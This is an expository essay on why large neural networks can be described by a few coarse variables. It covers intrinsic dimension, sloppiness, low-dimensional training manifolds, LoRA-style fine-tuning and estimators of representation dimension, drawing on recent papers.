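# Why large neural networks can be described by a few coarse variables

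## What does it mean for a network to depend on few coarse variables?

A large neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. There are too many to follow individually, but for many purposes this isn't necessary. A much shorter list of quantities often determines, to a good approximation, the course of training, the network's internal states and its score on a test. Physicists describe a box of gas in a similar way, and researchers are now trying to explain why this works for networks using tools from physics, statistics and information theory. But "depends on few variables" covers several different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

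### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is built from neurons. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes a neuron as a very simple function that takes a weighted sum of incoming signals and fires according to how that sum compares with a threshold. Neurons work in parallel in layers, and a deep network has several layers in sequence. The weights and thresholds are the network's parameters. For each input, such as an image, every neuron produces a number called its activation. The activations in a layer form a vector, which is that layer's representation of the input. In a trained network, the weights stay the same from one image to the next, while the representation changes.

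Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the gradient, and takes a small step the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. Weight space has one axis for each weight, so a network is a single point in it and training is a path.

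A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or uses, such as an edge in an image. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns how similar they are as a model sees them. One important kernel comes straight out of gradient descent. Suppose a training step raises the output $f$ on an input $x'$. The same step moves the output on another input $x$ by an amount proportional to

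$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

so two inputs are similar, in this sense, when learning about one changes the answer on the other.

### A gas, and what makes a macro-variable good

A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each with a position and a velocity, but you can work out how hard the air pushes on a piston without knowing any of them, because volume and temperature determine the pressure of a fixed amount of gas. Roberts and Yaida recall that engineers and physicists found such laws by studying steam engines, and that Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs only later derived them from the motion of molecules. In deep learning the order is reversed, as the essay *Thoughts on learning mechanics* also points out, because people wrote the microscopic rules themselves but lack a macroscopic description. The comparison calls for caution because, unlike the molecules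 in a room, a network's weights are finely tuned, and the network needs those particular tunings to produce useful output.

Temperature is a macro-variable, meaning a quantity computed from many microscopic ones that is enough to predict some behaviour of interest. Going from molecules to temperature is an example of coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables by averaging over or discarding the rest. It is easy to coarse-grain badly. For example, the sum of every seventh weight in a network is well defined but almost certainly useless for predicting the network's behaviour.

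Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give a criterion for telling good coarse variables from bad ones. An observer takes whatever she can measure and groups the possible histories of measurements, putting two histories together when they lead to the same probabilities for all later measurements. Knowing the group then predicts later measurements as well as knowing the whole history, and no coarser grouping predicts as well. Sometimes the present measurements alone identify the group. For example, the present pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium predict their own future values, and no further detail improves the prediction. When the present measurements are not enough, the observer has to add variables until they are. Shalizi and Moore also note that lumping all possible states into one makes prediction trivial, because the system is certain to remain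 in that single state. The criterion therefore has to specify what the variables should predict.

Mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another, turns this into a formula. Let $X$ be the full microscopic description, $Y$ the behaviour of interest and $M$ a quantity computed from $X$. Then $I(M;Y)$ can never exceed $I(X;Y)$, and a perfect macro-variable makes them equal. Networks will seldom meet that standard, so a usable version allows a shortfall:

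$$I(X;Y) - I(M;Y) \le \varepsilon.$$

We choose both $Y$ and $\varepsilon$. Average loss may show which of two language models predicts text better overall, but it barely helps predict whether either will answer a particular question about tax law correctly. Similarly, a single temperature is enough to describe a gas pushing a piston, but describing wind requires local densities. Shalizi and Moore stress that physicists have validated both levels of description for many of the same systems.

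Researchers disagree about whether deep learning as a whole has good macro-variables. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (April 2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose that it does. They expect a theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", that describes coarse aggregate statistics instead of individual weights and makes quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They cite exactly solvable toy models, the simpler behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite size, empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings such as the step size, and regularities that very different networks share. They admit large gaps, such as the lack of a formal definition of a feature. The reviewer in *Quick paper review*, on the Alignment Forum, calls the paper a manifesto and objects that the research has mostly explained known phenomena after the fact,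 with rules for scaling up training settings as the notable practical exception. The reviewer adds that such a theory would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely concede this, since they leave internal mechanisms to interpretability research. Their proposal is best read as a conjecture that macro-variables exist for certain questions, each of which needs its own test.

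### Four claims about "few"

People who call networks low-dimensional may have any of these in mind:

- Few directions in weight space matter.
- Representations occupy few dimensions.
- The functions that networks reach in training form a thin set among all possible functions.
- Few numbers predict performance.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, illustrate the claim about weights with a toy problem. It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the loss is lowest whenever the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave 990 independent directions in which the weights can move from any solution without raising the loss. The constraints on a real network can't be counted by hand, so they fixed a random starting point and let training move the weights only within $d$ randomly chosen directions,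 raising $d$ until the network worked. A network with 199,210 weights for recognising handwritten digits needed about 750 directions.

"Worked" meant reaching 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. When Li and colleagues required full accuracy, the count varied widely and in some cases rose nearly to the total number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) warns that a related estimate also depends on the chosen tolerance, as well as on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps.

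A direction in weight space can matter for the gradient but hardly matter for progress in training. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the few directions along which the loss curves most sharply, which suggests that learning happens there. But in the experiments of *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), steps confined to the sharp directions stopped lowering the loss, and steps that avoided them lowered it as well as ordinary training did. According to *BSFA* (2025), the sharp directions mostly determine whether training stays stable, while the remaining ones strongly affect its speed. The result also depends on how the directions are divided. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) divides weight space differently and finds that training fails when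 it is confined to the large remaining subspace, the "bulk".

SigLIP, a model that relates images to text, represents each image as a vector of 768 numbers. *Twins* (2026) estimates that these vectors lie near a surface of only about 15 dimensions. This estimate describes the model's activations and does not establish how many weights the model needs to produce them.

The claim about functions concerns only a network's outputs. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) represents a network by the probabilities it assigns to every class for every example, a list of between a million and a hundred million numbers. Training traces a path through the space of such lists, and the paths of networks with many architectures and sizes, trained by different methods, stay on the same low-dimensional set. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness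 in Neural Networks* (2025) traces this low dimensionality to the task and gives an argument against the alternative explanation that the networks are unable to produce predictions outside the set.

Performance is the coarsest of the four. Simon and colleagues note that, within a family of architectures, test loss varies predictably with three numbers: computation, amount of data and network size.

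One of these claims can hold without the others. The networks that share a thin set of functions have different numbers of weights, so they have no common weight space in which to share directions. Restricting training to 750 random directions does not prevent a network's hidden-layer activations from spreading over every available dimension. In lazy training, which Simon and colleagues describe, a small network whose output is multiplied by a large number can learn its task while its weights barely move. Its function changes a great deal, but its representations stay almost exactly as they were at random initialisation, so their dimension reflects the starting point rather than what the network learned. A formula may also correctly predict that two networks will each misclassify 500 of 10,000 test images, even if they have no errors in common.

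If training can move along only $d$ directions in weight space, the functions it can reach form a set of at most $d$ dimensions, because the map from weights to functions is smooth and a smooth map cannot increase dimension. But this set may curve and span many more than $d$ directions in the space of predictions.

### Ways of counting

When a network processes many inputs, its activations at one layer form a cloud of points in a space with one axis per neuron. The covariance matrix of the cloud describes how the activations vary together. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, are the principal components of the cloud. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks one of these directions, and it equals the variance of the cloud along that direction. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the spectrum.

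The crudest count is the rank, the number of eigenvalues that are not zero. It treats a huge eigenvalue and a minute one alike. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on signals between groups of brain cells, has an example in which the link is formally ten-dimensional and effectively close to two. A common remedy is to count the components needed to reach some share of the variance, often 95%. Another is the participation ratio, which, as *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) points out, avoids an arbitrary threshold:

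$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that if one of the $n$ eigenvalues is made slightly smaller, the ratio falls to between $n-1$ and $n$, while the rank does not change. The ratio can be computed for any spectrum. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it to both activations and weight matrices, and a participation ratio of 5 means something different in each case.

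Two simple spectra show how much the choice of count can matter. In one, each eigenvalue is the previous one divided by $e \approx 2.72$. In the other, the $k$-th eigenvalue is $1/k^2$.

| | $1, e^{-1}, e^{-2}, \dots$ | $1, 1/4, 1/9, \dots$ |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Variance in the top three directions | 95% | 83% |
| Directions needed for 95% | 3 | 12 |
| Directions needed for 99% | 5 | 61 |

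The two are nearly the same by participation ratio but differ by a factor of twelve at a tolerance of 1%. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so a long tail of small ones barely affects it. This is harmless if the tail is noise, but misleading if the behaviour of interest depends on it. Variance is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a later layer can amplify a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

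All these counts assume flat shapes. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of cities on a globe. Three coordinates place each city in space, but latitude and longitude carry nearly the same information, so the intrinsic dimension is two. Principal components would report three. Linear methods in general give only an upper limit when the surface is curved, as *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) explains. (Li and colleagues use the term "intrinsic dimension" for their count of weight directions, which is another quantity.)

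A popular estimator of intrinsic dimension $d$, which *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies to large networks, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the chance that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $m$ is $m^{-d}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. The estimator fits $d$ to the observed ratios. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) shows a weakness of this method. If one coordinate is stretched far enough, a finite sample looks like a line, so the measured dimension falls to one even though the surface's true dimension is unchanged.

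For weights, the natural tool is the Fisher information matrix, which expresses how strongly a model's predictions change with small changes in each combination of parameters. When a model makes predictions $y_i$ with equal, independent Gaussian errors of unit size, its entries are

$$g_{\mu\nu} = \sum_i \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_\mu}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_\nu}.$$

If the only prediction is $\theta_1+\theta_2$, the eigenvalues are 2, for raising both parameters together, and 0, for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) call parameter combinations stiff if changing them strongly affects the predictions and sloppy if it has little effect. In models from many sciences, they find that each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly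 constant factor, with no clear boundary between stiff and sloppy. In physical models, the stiff combinations can be familiar macroscopic quantities, such as the diffusion constant in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013).

Fisher eigenvalues can also mislead because they depend on the units of the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters and two predictions, $y_1=\theta_1$ and $y_2=\theta_2$. Both eigenvalues are 1. If $\theta_2$ is expressed in units a thousand times smaller, its eigenvalue drops to one millionth, so the parameter looks sloppy even though the predictions haven't changed. Many networks can be rescaled in a similar way. With a common type of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights changes the sensitivities but leaves the function the same. Transtrum and colleagues therefore measure the widths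 of the set of possible predictions in different directions, which do not depend on how the parameters are expressed. In the sloppy models they examine, these widths also shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next.

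## How few directions do trained networks use?

In the sloppy models of Transtrum and colleagues, the equations limit which predictions are possible. Large deep networks have no such limit, because they can fit even random labels. If their predictions still stay within a thin set during training, something other than the equations must keep them there. The first step is to measure how thin that set is.

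### Predictions

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* studies six network architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 training images. One architecture was fully connected, so each neuron received signals from every neuron in the previous layer. Four were convolutional, sliding the same small filters across the image, and one was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine them. The team also varied the optimiser (three kinds), the number of images per step, the penalty on large weights, the use of cropped and flipped images, and the random starting weights. Discarding failed runs left 2,296 configurations. Saving each network about 70 times during training gave 151,407 snapshots.

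To compare two snapshots $u$ and $v$, they used the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends only on the probabilities $p(c)$ that each network assigns to the $C$ classes for each of $N$ images:

$$d_B(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

If the networks agree exactly, the inner sum is 1 for every image and the distance is 0. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% is about 1.15 away from one that is certain and correct on every image. Some other distances saturate when there are many images, so nearly all pairs of networks look equally far apart.

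The team then turned the table of distances into coordinates using intensive principal component analysis, or InPCA. This method centres the table by subtracting row and column averages, multiplies it by $-1/2$, and uses the eigenvectors of the result as axes. Unlike in ordinary principal component analysis, some eigenvalues can be negative. Separation along an axis with a negative eigenvalue reduces the distance between two points, as separation in time does in relativity. The second most important axis for CIFAR-10 has a negative eigenvalue, so a plot of the first few axes can make two similar networks look far apart.

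The score for keeping only the top $d$ axes is the "explained stress":

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\lambda_k^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}}$$

| Predictions on | Top 3 dimensions | Top 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

The space of possible predictions on the CIFAR-10 training images has 450,000 dimensions, so 50 is a tiny fraction. But explained stress can be higher than the share of variance for the same number of directions. In the $1/k^2$ spectrum from the previous section, five directions reach 95% explained stress, but it takes twelve to reach 95% of the variance. The ImageNet figures come from a much smaller experiment, with 792 snapshots of three architectures.

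The 2025 follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, reports 71% for two dimensions, consistent with the original 76% for three, and repeats the 98% for fifty. It gives the networks' sizes as 0.6 to 50 million weights, whereas the original lists 0.3 to 43.9 million.

A single number, a network's "progress", captures much of the variation. Progress is measured along the shortest path from the uniform guess, where every class has equal probability, to the correct labels, at the point nearest the network's predictions. It accounts for 95% of the variance in training error across snapshots and 88% of the variance in test error. A large convolutional network follows almost the same route as a small one of the same type but gets further along it in the same number of steps. Routes differ more between architectures than between optimisers, and the random starting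 weights barely affect them.

The leading axes also have a fairly simple meaning. After removing the snapshots that lay far from the rest, the team rebuilt the coordinates from just four points: the uniform guess, the correct labels, an average of networks early in training and an average late in training. The new coordinates preserved the distances about as well as the originals. One possible reason is that all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard images last.

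Part of this simplicity comes from where training starts. Newly initialised networks usually lie close to the uniform guess, whatever their architecture, and the successful ones all finish close to the correct labels. Paths with the same two ends have less room to differ. (Some untrained ImageNet networks were an exception. Their normalisation layers had unsuitable initial settings, which put them far from the uniform guess, so the team left the first ImageNet snapshot out of its plots.)

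To remove the common starting point, the team first trained networks on randomly assigned labels and then switched them to the correct ones. The networks moved back towards the uniform guess rather than straight towards the correct labels. Within about three passes through the data, most were no more than 0.15 from the ordinary route, which is roughly the distance between the routes of two different configurations. The top three dimensions explained more than 87% of the stress in this experiment. The experiment covered only one architecture and one optimiser, but it suggests that the shared route attracts networks that start elsewhere. The team attributes the low dimension to the structure of the data as well as to the usual starting point.

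About 1,500 snapshots, from 370 runs, lay off the shared route. Their error rate matched that of uniform guessing, but their predicted probabilities were far from uniform. More than half of those runs later reached zero training error, so a network can leave the thin set and still learn the task.

### Weights

None of this implies that the weights share a few directions. The same team checked the weights of networks with the same architecture but different random starts, and found no low-dimensional flat subspace containing them. The share of variance in the leading directions fell in proportion to the number of starts, as expected if each new start added its own directions.

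Early results suggested that a single training run uses only a few directions. The sharp directions that *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* identified are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. There is one for each class, and the subspace they span changes slowly. If learning happened mostly within that subspace, a ten-class problem would need ten directions instead of millions.

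But the gradient can point mostly along directions that contribute little to learning, as the later experiments in the previous section indicate. A loss with two weights shows how:

$$L(x,y) = 50x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

At $x=0.05$ and $y=1$ the gradient is $(5, 1)$, so 96% of its squared length lies along the sharp direction $x$. With a step size of 0.02, $x$ alternates between 0.05 and $-0.05$, while $y$ shrinks by 2% at every step and accounts for all of the fall in loss. The loss would therefore fall just as fast if you deleted the $x$ part of each step, and would not fall at all if you kept only that part. Real networks are messier, but the example shows why the length of the gradient in a direction is a poor guide to how much the network learns there.

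Random-subspace training, the method behind Li and colleagues' figure of 750 directions, measures something else. In symbols, it sets

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $d$ columns, and training adjusts only $z$. In their toy problem with ten constraints, a random flat set of $d$ dimensions will almost certainly meet the 990-dimensional set of solutions once $d + 990 \ge 1000$, that is, once $d$ reaches 10. So the method counts constraints, and it doesn't find ten special directions, because almost any ten random ones will do. For a real network, the solution set is curved and "solution" depends on the required accuracy, but the same logic explains how a few hundred arbitrary directions out of 199,210 can be enough.

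Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, can work with far fewer adjustable numbers than the model has weights. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns and the correction has rank $r$, then $B$ and $A$ together contain $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 1, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training starts with $B=0$, so the model initially behaves as it would without the correction.

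*How Low Can You Go* (2026) shows how much further the number of trained parameters can shrink on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. LoRA trains about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. A variant, LoRA-XS, takes the leading singular directions of each weight matrix, which are the input and output directions along which the matrix acts most strongly, and trains only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ that mixes them. This requires 196 parameters at rank 1, one for each adapted weight matrix, and about 200,000 at rank 32. A third method, TinyLoRA, writes every $R$ as a combination of $u$ fixed random matrices and uses the same $u$ coefficients throughout the model, so it trains only $u$ parameters, and $u$ can be any number down to one.

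*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), which introduced TinyLoRA, reports that the method's updates often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning and often fit in less than a kilobyte, enough for about 500 numbers at 16-bit precision. The method works less well on smaller models or without reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. So 13 can't be the number of directions that fine-tuning needs in general. It also doesn't measure the complexity of reasoning, because the model's billions of weights already contain most of what it needs, and each of the 13 numbers changes weight matrices throughout the model. A plausible reading is that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has, though the parameter count alone doesn't establish that.

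Experiments that vary the number of parameters also need to control for the speed of training. In TinyLoRA, the optimiser Adam moves every coefficient by about the same amount $\eta$ at each step. Each random matrix has size about $r$, so moving $u$ coefficients changes $R$ by about $\eta r\sqrt{u}$. With $\eta$ unchanged, going from 1 to 100 coefficients makes each step ten times as large, and a larger adapter might do better only because it trains faster. *How Low Can You Go* therefore sets the learning rate so that adapters of different sizes take equal steps in weight space.

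*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) makes the more ambitious proposal that different trained models share a subspace of weights. The CIFAR-10 experiment found no such subspace across random starts, but the two could be compatible if the models sharing a subspace started from the same weights, as fine-tuned copies of one model do, or if a method first aligns their neurons. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's position in weight space but not its function, so unaligned networks can look more different than they are. A convincing test must also use models that were not used to construct the subspace, because ten weight vectors always fit in a ten-dimensional subspace, even if they are random.

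### Representations

For activations, most recent estimates use the two-neighbour method from the previous section, whose formula follows from volumes. If the points have constant density in $d$ dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest, at distance $r_2$. A ball with a radius $m$ times smaller has $m^{-d}$ of the volume, so this is the chance that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$, and inverting the average over $n$ points gives the estimate:

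$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}$$

In twenty dimensions, half of the points have a second neighbour less than 3.5% further away than their first. Small distortions of distance can therefore change the answer considerably.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) applied this estimator to six language models reading Wikipedia passages, with about 1,800 activation vectors per layer. A second estimator, based on maximum likelihood, uses more neighbours for each point. The width is the number of coordinates in each vector.

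| Model | Width | Peak, two neighbours | Peak, more neighbours | Final layer, more neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In all six models, the two-neighbour estimate rises from the early layers to a peak in the middle, then falls towards the output. The peak hardly increases as the width grows from 768 to 2,048.

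In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, and also looked at simpler tasks such as arithmetic. They used only the vector for the last token (a token is a word or part of a word), where the model must commit to an answer. Their estimates mostly lay between 5 and 37, in models with widths of 768 to 4,096. The rise and fall was clear in the output of each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. It was smoother in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

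On some tasks, accuracy jumped just after the peak, which would be consistent with the model gathering information and then compressing it into a decision. Joshi and colleagues present this only as a correlation. The dimension of the final layer was also a weak predictor of which models did well, and its correlation with accuracy disappeared among the models that beat the baseline.

### What the estimators measure

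Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rise in early layers can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning they stretch distances by at most some fixed factor $K$. If data have dimension $d$ near a point, the share of the data within a small radius $r$ shrinks like $r^d$. The layer maps all of that data to within $Kr$ of the point's image. The share within $Kr$ of the image therefore can't shrink faster than $r^d$, so the dimension can't increase.

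The estimate can go up, however. If 300 points are scattered on a ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide, neighbouring points are typically a few millimetres apart, so the ribbon looks like a line and the estimate is close to one. If a layer then stretches the width to a metre, the estimate rises to about two, although the ribbon was already two-dimensional. An early rise in a network might similarly mean that the layers amplify variation that was previously too small to affect the estimate. That would change the representation without adding new dimensions.

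Applying the theorem to language models requires some care. The last token's vector depends on the earlier tokens' vectors in the previous layer as well as its own, so it can take in variation that was in those other vectors. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so the set of possible prompts is countable and its dimension, strictly defined, is zero. The estimates for language are better understood as an effective dimension at the scale of the distances between sampled points.

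When $n$ points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, the typical distance from the centre to the nearest point is about $n^{-1/d}$ of the radius. For 1,800 points in twenty dimensions this is 69%, so the "local" neighbourhood extends over much of the cloud. Reducing the distance to 10% would take $10^{20}$ points. Schulte and Rügamer show that the usual dimension estimators underestimate high dimensions, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension increases.

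The measured dimension also depends on the choice of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured a much higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions in Qwen3-8B when their samples contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

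They traced the reversal to clusters. Vectors for the same word in different contexts lie close together, so an estimator that looks only at near neighbours may see a single word's cluster. If it looks further, it sees how the clusters of different words are arranged. For $N$ samples spread equally over $n$ words, an estimator that looks as far as the $k$-th neighbour starts to leave the cluster when

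$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

With 10,000 samples and $k=128$, this transition happens at about 78 words. On average, the original preposition sample was on one side of this threshold and the noun sample was on the other, so the first comparison was between two different quantities. The formula predicted the transition at every scale Osman and colleagues tried, from 16 to 512 neighbours, with no fitted constants.

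Input length also has a large effect on the estimated dimension. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) again found the mid-layer peak in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The peak's height largely followed the length of the text, and was highest for 100-word passages and much lower for sentences of 8 to 13 words. The paper also compared nearly identical sentences, such as "the blacksmith is babbling *and* the politicians are doubting" and the same sentence with "that" in place of "and". The version with "that", which nests one clause inside another, consistently had the higher estimate from around the middle layers onwards. Because the two versions had the same length and almost the same words, this difference is better evidence about the models than any of the absolute values.

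### Which counts can be compared

The 71% and 76% for predictions are directly comparable because both papers use the same distance and score on the CIFAR-10 experiment. The trainable parameter counts of LoRA, LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA are comparable when the model, task, required accuracy and training method are the same. Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be compared across layers or models within a study that keeps the text, number of samples and estimator fixed. Mabrok's peaks fall inside the range of Joshi and colleagues, but the overlap is weak confirmation because one study sampled every token of Wikipedia passages and the other sampled only the last token of each prompt.

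The 50 dimensions for predictions, 750 for the digit network's weights, 13 for fine-tuning and roughly 20 for activations can't be compared directly, because they describe different objects and come from methods that treat curvature differently. For example, a single training run traces a curve through the space of predictions. The two-neighbour method would ideally assign that curve a dimension of one, however much it bends, while InPCA might need dozens of axes to reproduce it. Similarly, activations with an estimated dimension of 20 may lie on a curved surface that extends along hundreds of a layer's directions.

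## How much of the simplicity comes from the data?

Large networks can fit even random labels, so limited flexibility can't explain why their predictions stay within a thin set during ordinary training. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao and colleagues argue that this comes from the task, meaning the inputs and their labels. This argument is easiest to assess after looking at models whose equations do restrict their predictions.

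### Sloppy models and sloppy data

The term "sloppy" comes from systems biology, where researchers had built large systems of differential equations to describe how proteins or genes regulate one another. The equations contained many unknown reaction rates, which experiments could hardly determine because some could change by orders of magnitude and the model would still fit the data. The models still predicted new data well, sometimes even for drug regimens very different from those used to fit them.

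Smoothness alone can make a model sloppy. Suppose the output depends on a single input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and write it as a power series with coefficients $\varphi_k(w)$ that depend on the weights $w$. If the series converges out to some distance $R>1$, and the weights stay within a bounded region, then

$$|\varphi_k(w)| \le c\,R^{-k}$$

for some constant $c$. With $R=2$, the limit on the coefficient of $x^{10}$ is about a thousandth of the limit on the constant term. However many weights the model has, its possible predictions form a shape that is long in a few directions and extremely thin in the rest. Mao and colleagues call this a hyper-ribbon.

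A trained network can also look sloppy if you only examine small changes to its weights. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) studies a classifier with about 270,000 parameters and finds a handful of stiff directions, one per class, followed by a long tail of eigenvalues with density close to $1/\lambda$. Such a tail has as many eigenvalues between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, which is the sloppy pattern. But larger changes to the weights can make a flexible network fit random labels, so this local measurement doesn't explain why training stays within a thin set.

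The inputs may explain part of the simplicity. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. If two standardised pixels have a correlation of 0.95, their correlation matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.95 for the two brightening together and 0.05 for one brightening as the other darkens. Mao and colleagues computed the eigenvalue spectra of CIFAR-10 photographs, Wikipedia text and one-second recordings of birds. In all three, the eigenvalues cover many orders of magnitude and are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. The paper calls such data sloppy. Words have no natural numerical values, so the team represented the text with the internal vectors of BERT, a trained language model. The text spectrum therefore partly reflects what BERT had learned.

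### A model simple enough to solve

The effect of a sloppy spectrum on training is easiest to see in a linear model, which predicts $\hat y = w\cdot x$. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, and let $r$ be the list of residuals, the differences between predictions and targets. The loss is $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i r_i^2$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is $X^\top r/n$. A gradient step of size $a$ therefore changes the weights by $-aX^\top r/n$ and the predictions by $-aXX^\top r/n$. The targets don't move, so

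$$r_{t+1} = (I-aK)\,r_t, \qquad K=\frac{XX^\top}{n}, \qquad r_t=(I-aK)^t\,r_0.$$

The entry of $K$ for two examples is their dot product divided by $n$. Apart from the division by $n$, this is the kernel that gradient descent produced in the first section, because the gradient of $w\cdot x$ with respect to $w$ is $x$.

Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the residual by $1-a\lambda$. With $a=0.5$, four eigenvalues give very different results:

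| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Fraction of residual left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

The model has nearly finished learning two of the patterns, has covered 39% of the distance on the third and has barely begun the fourth. Thousands more patterns with even smaller eigenvalues would add almost nothing to the path. There is also less to learn along these patterns if the true weights are random, with equal variance in every direction, because the target's expected squared size along each eigenvector is then proportional to that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Under this assumption, the four patterns in the table would account for about 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.09% of the target's expected squared size.

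Mao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the predictions of many such runs, at every step, with different random initial weights. Three quantities control how many dimensions the runs occupy:

- the decay of the eigenvalues of $K$, which the analysis takes to be $\lambda_i=e^{-(i-1)c}$;
- the scale of the true weights, and so of the target, relative to the initial weights;
- the number of steps $T$.

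Every run approaches the same target, and this shared motion dominates the leading dimensions. Differences in the initial weights scatter the runs and dominate the remaining dimensions. If the true weights are more than about nine times as large as the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance over a broad range of training times and decay rates.

The low-dimensional description fails most clearly when the initial weights are large and the eigenvalues fall slowly, because the runs then start far apart in many directions. Longer training can also add dimensions. Directions with large eigenvalues begin with more scatter but lose it sooner, so over a long run each direction that training has had time to reach contributes a similar total amount of scatter. Training reaches about $\ln(2aT)/c$ directions. Ten times as many steps add one direction if each eigenvalue is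 a tenth of the one before, but more than twenty if each is only about 10% smaller.

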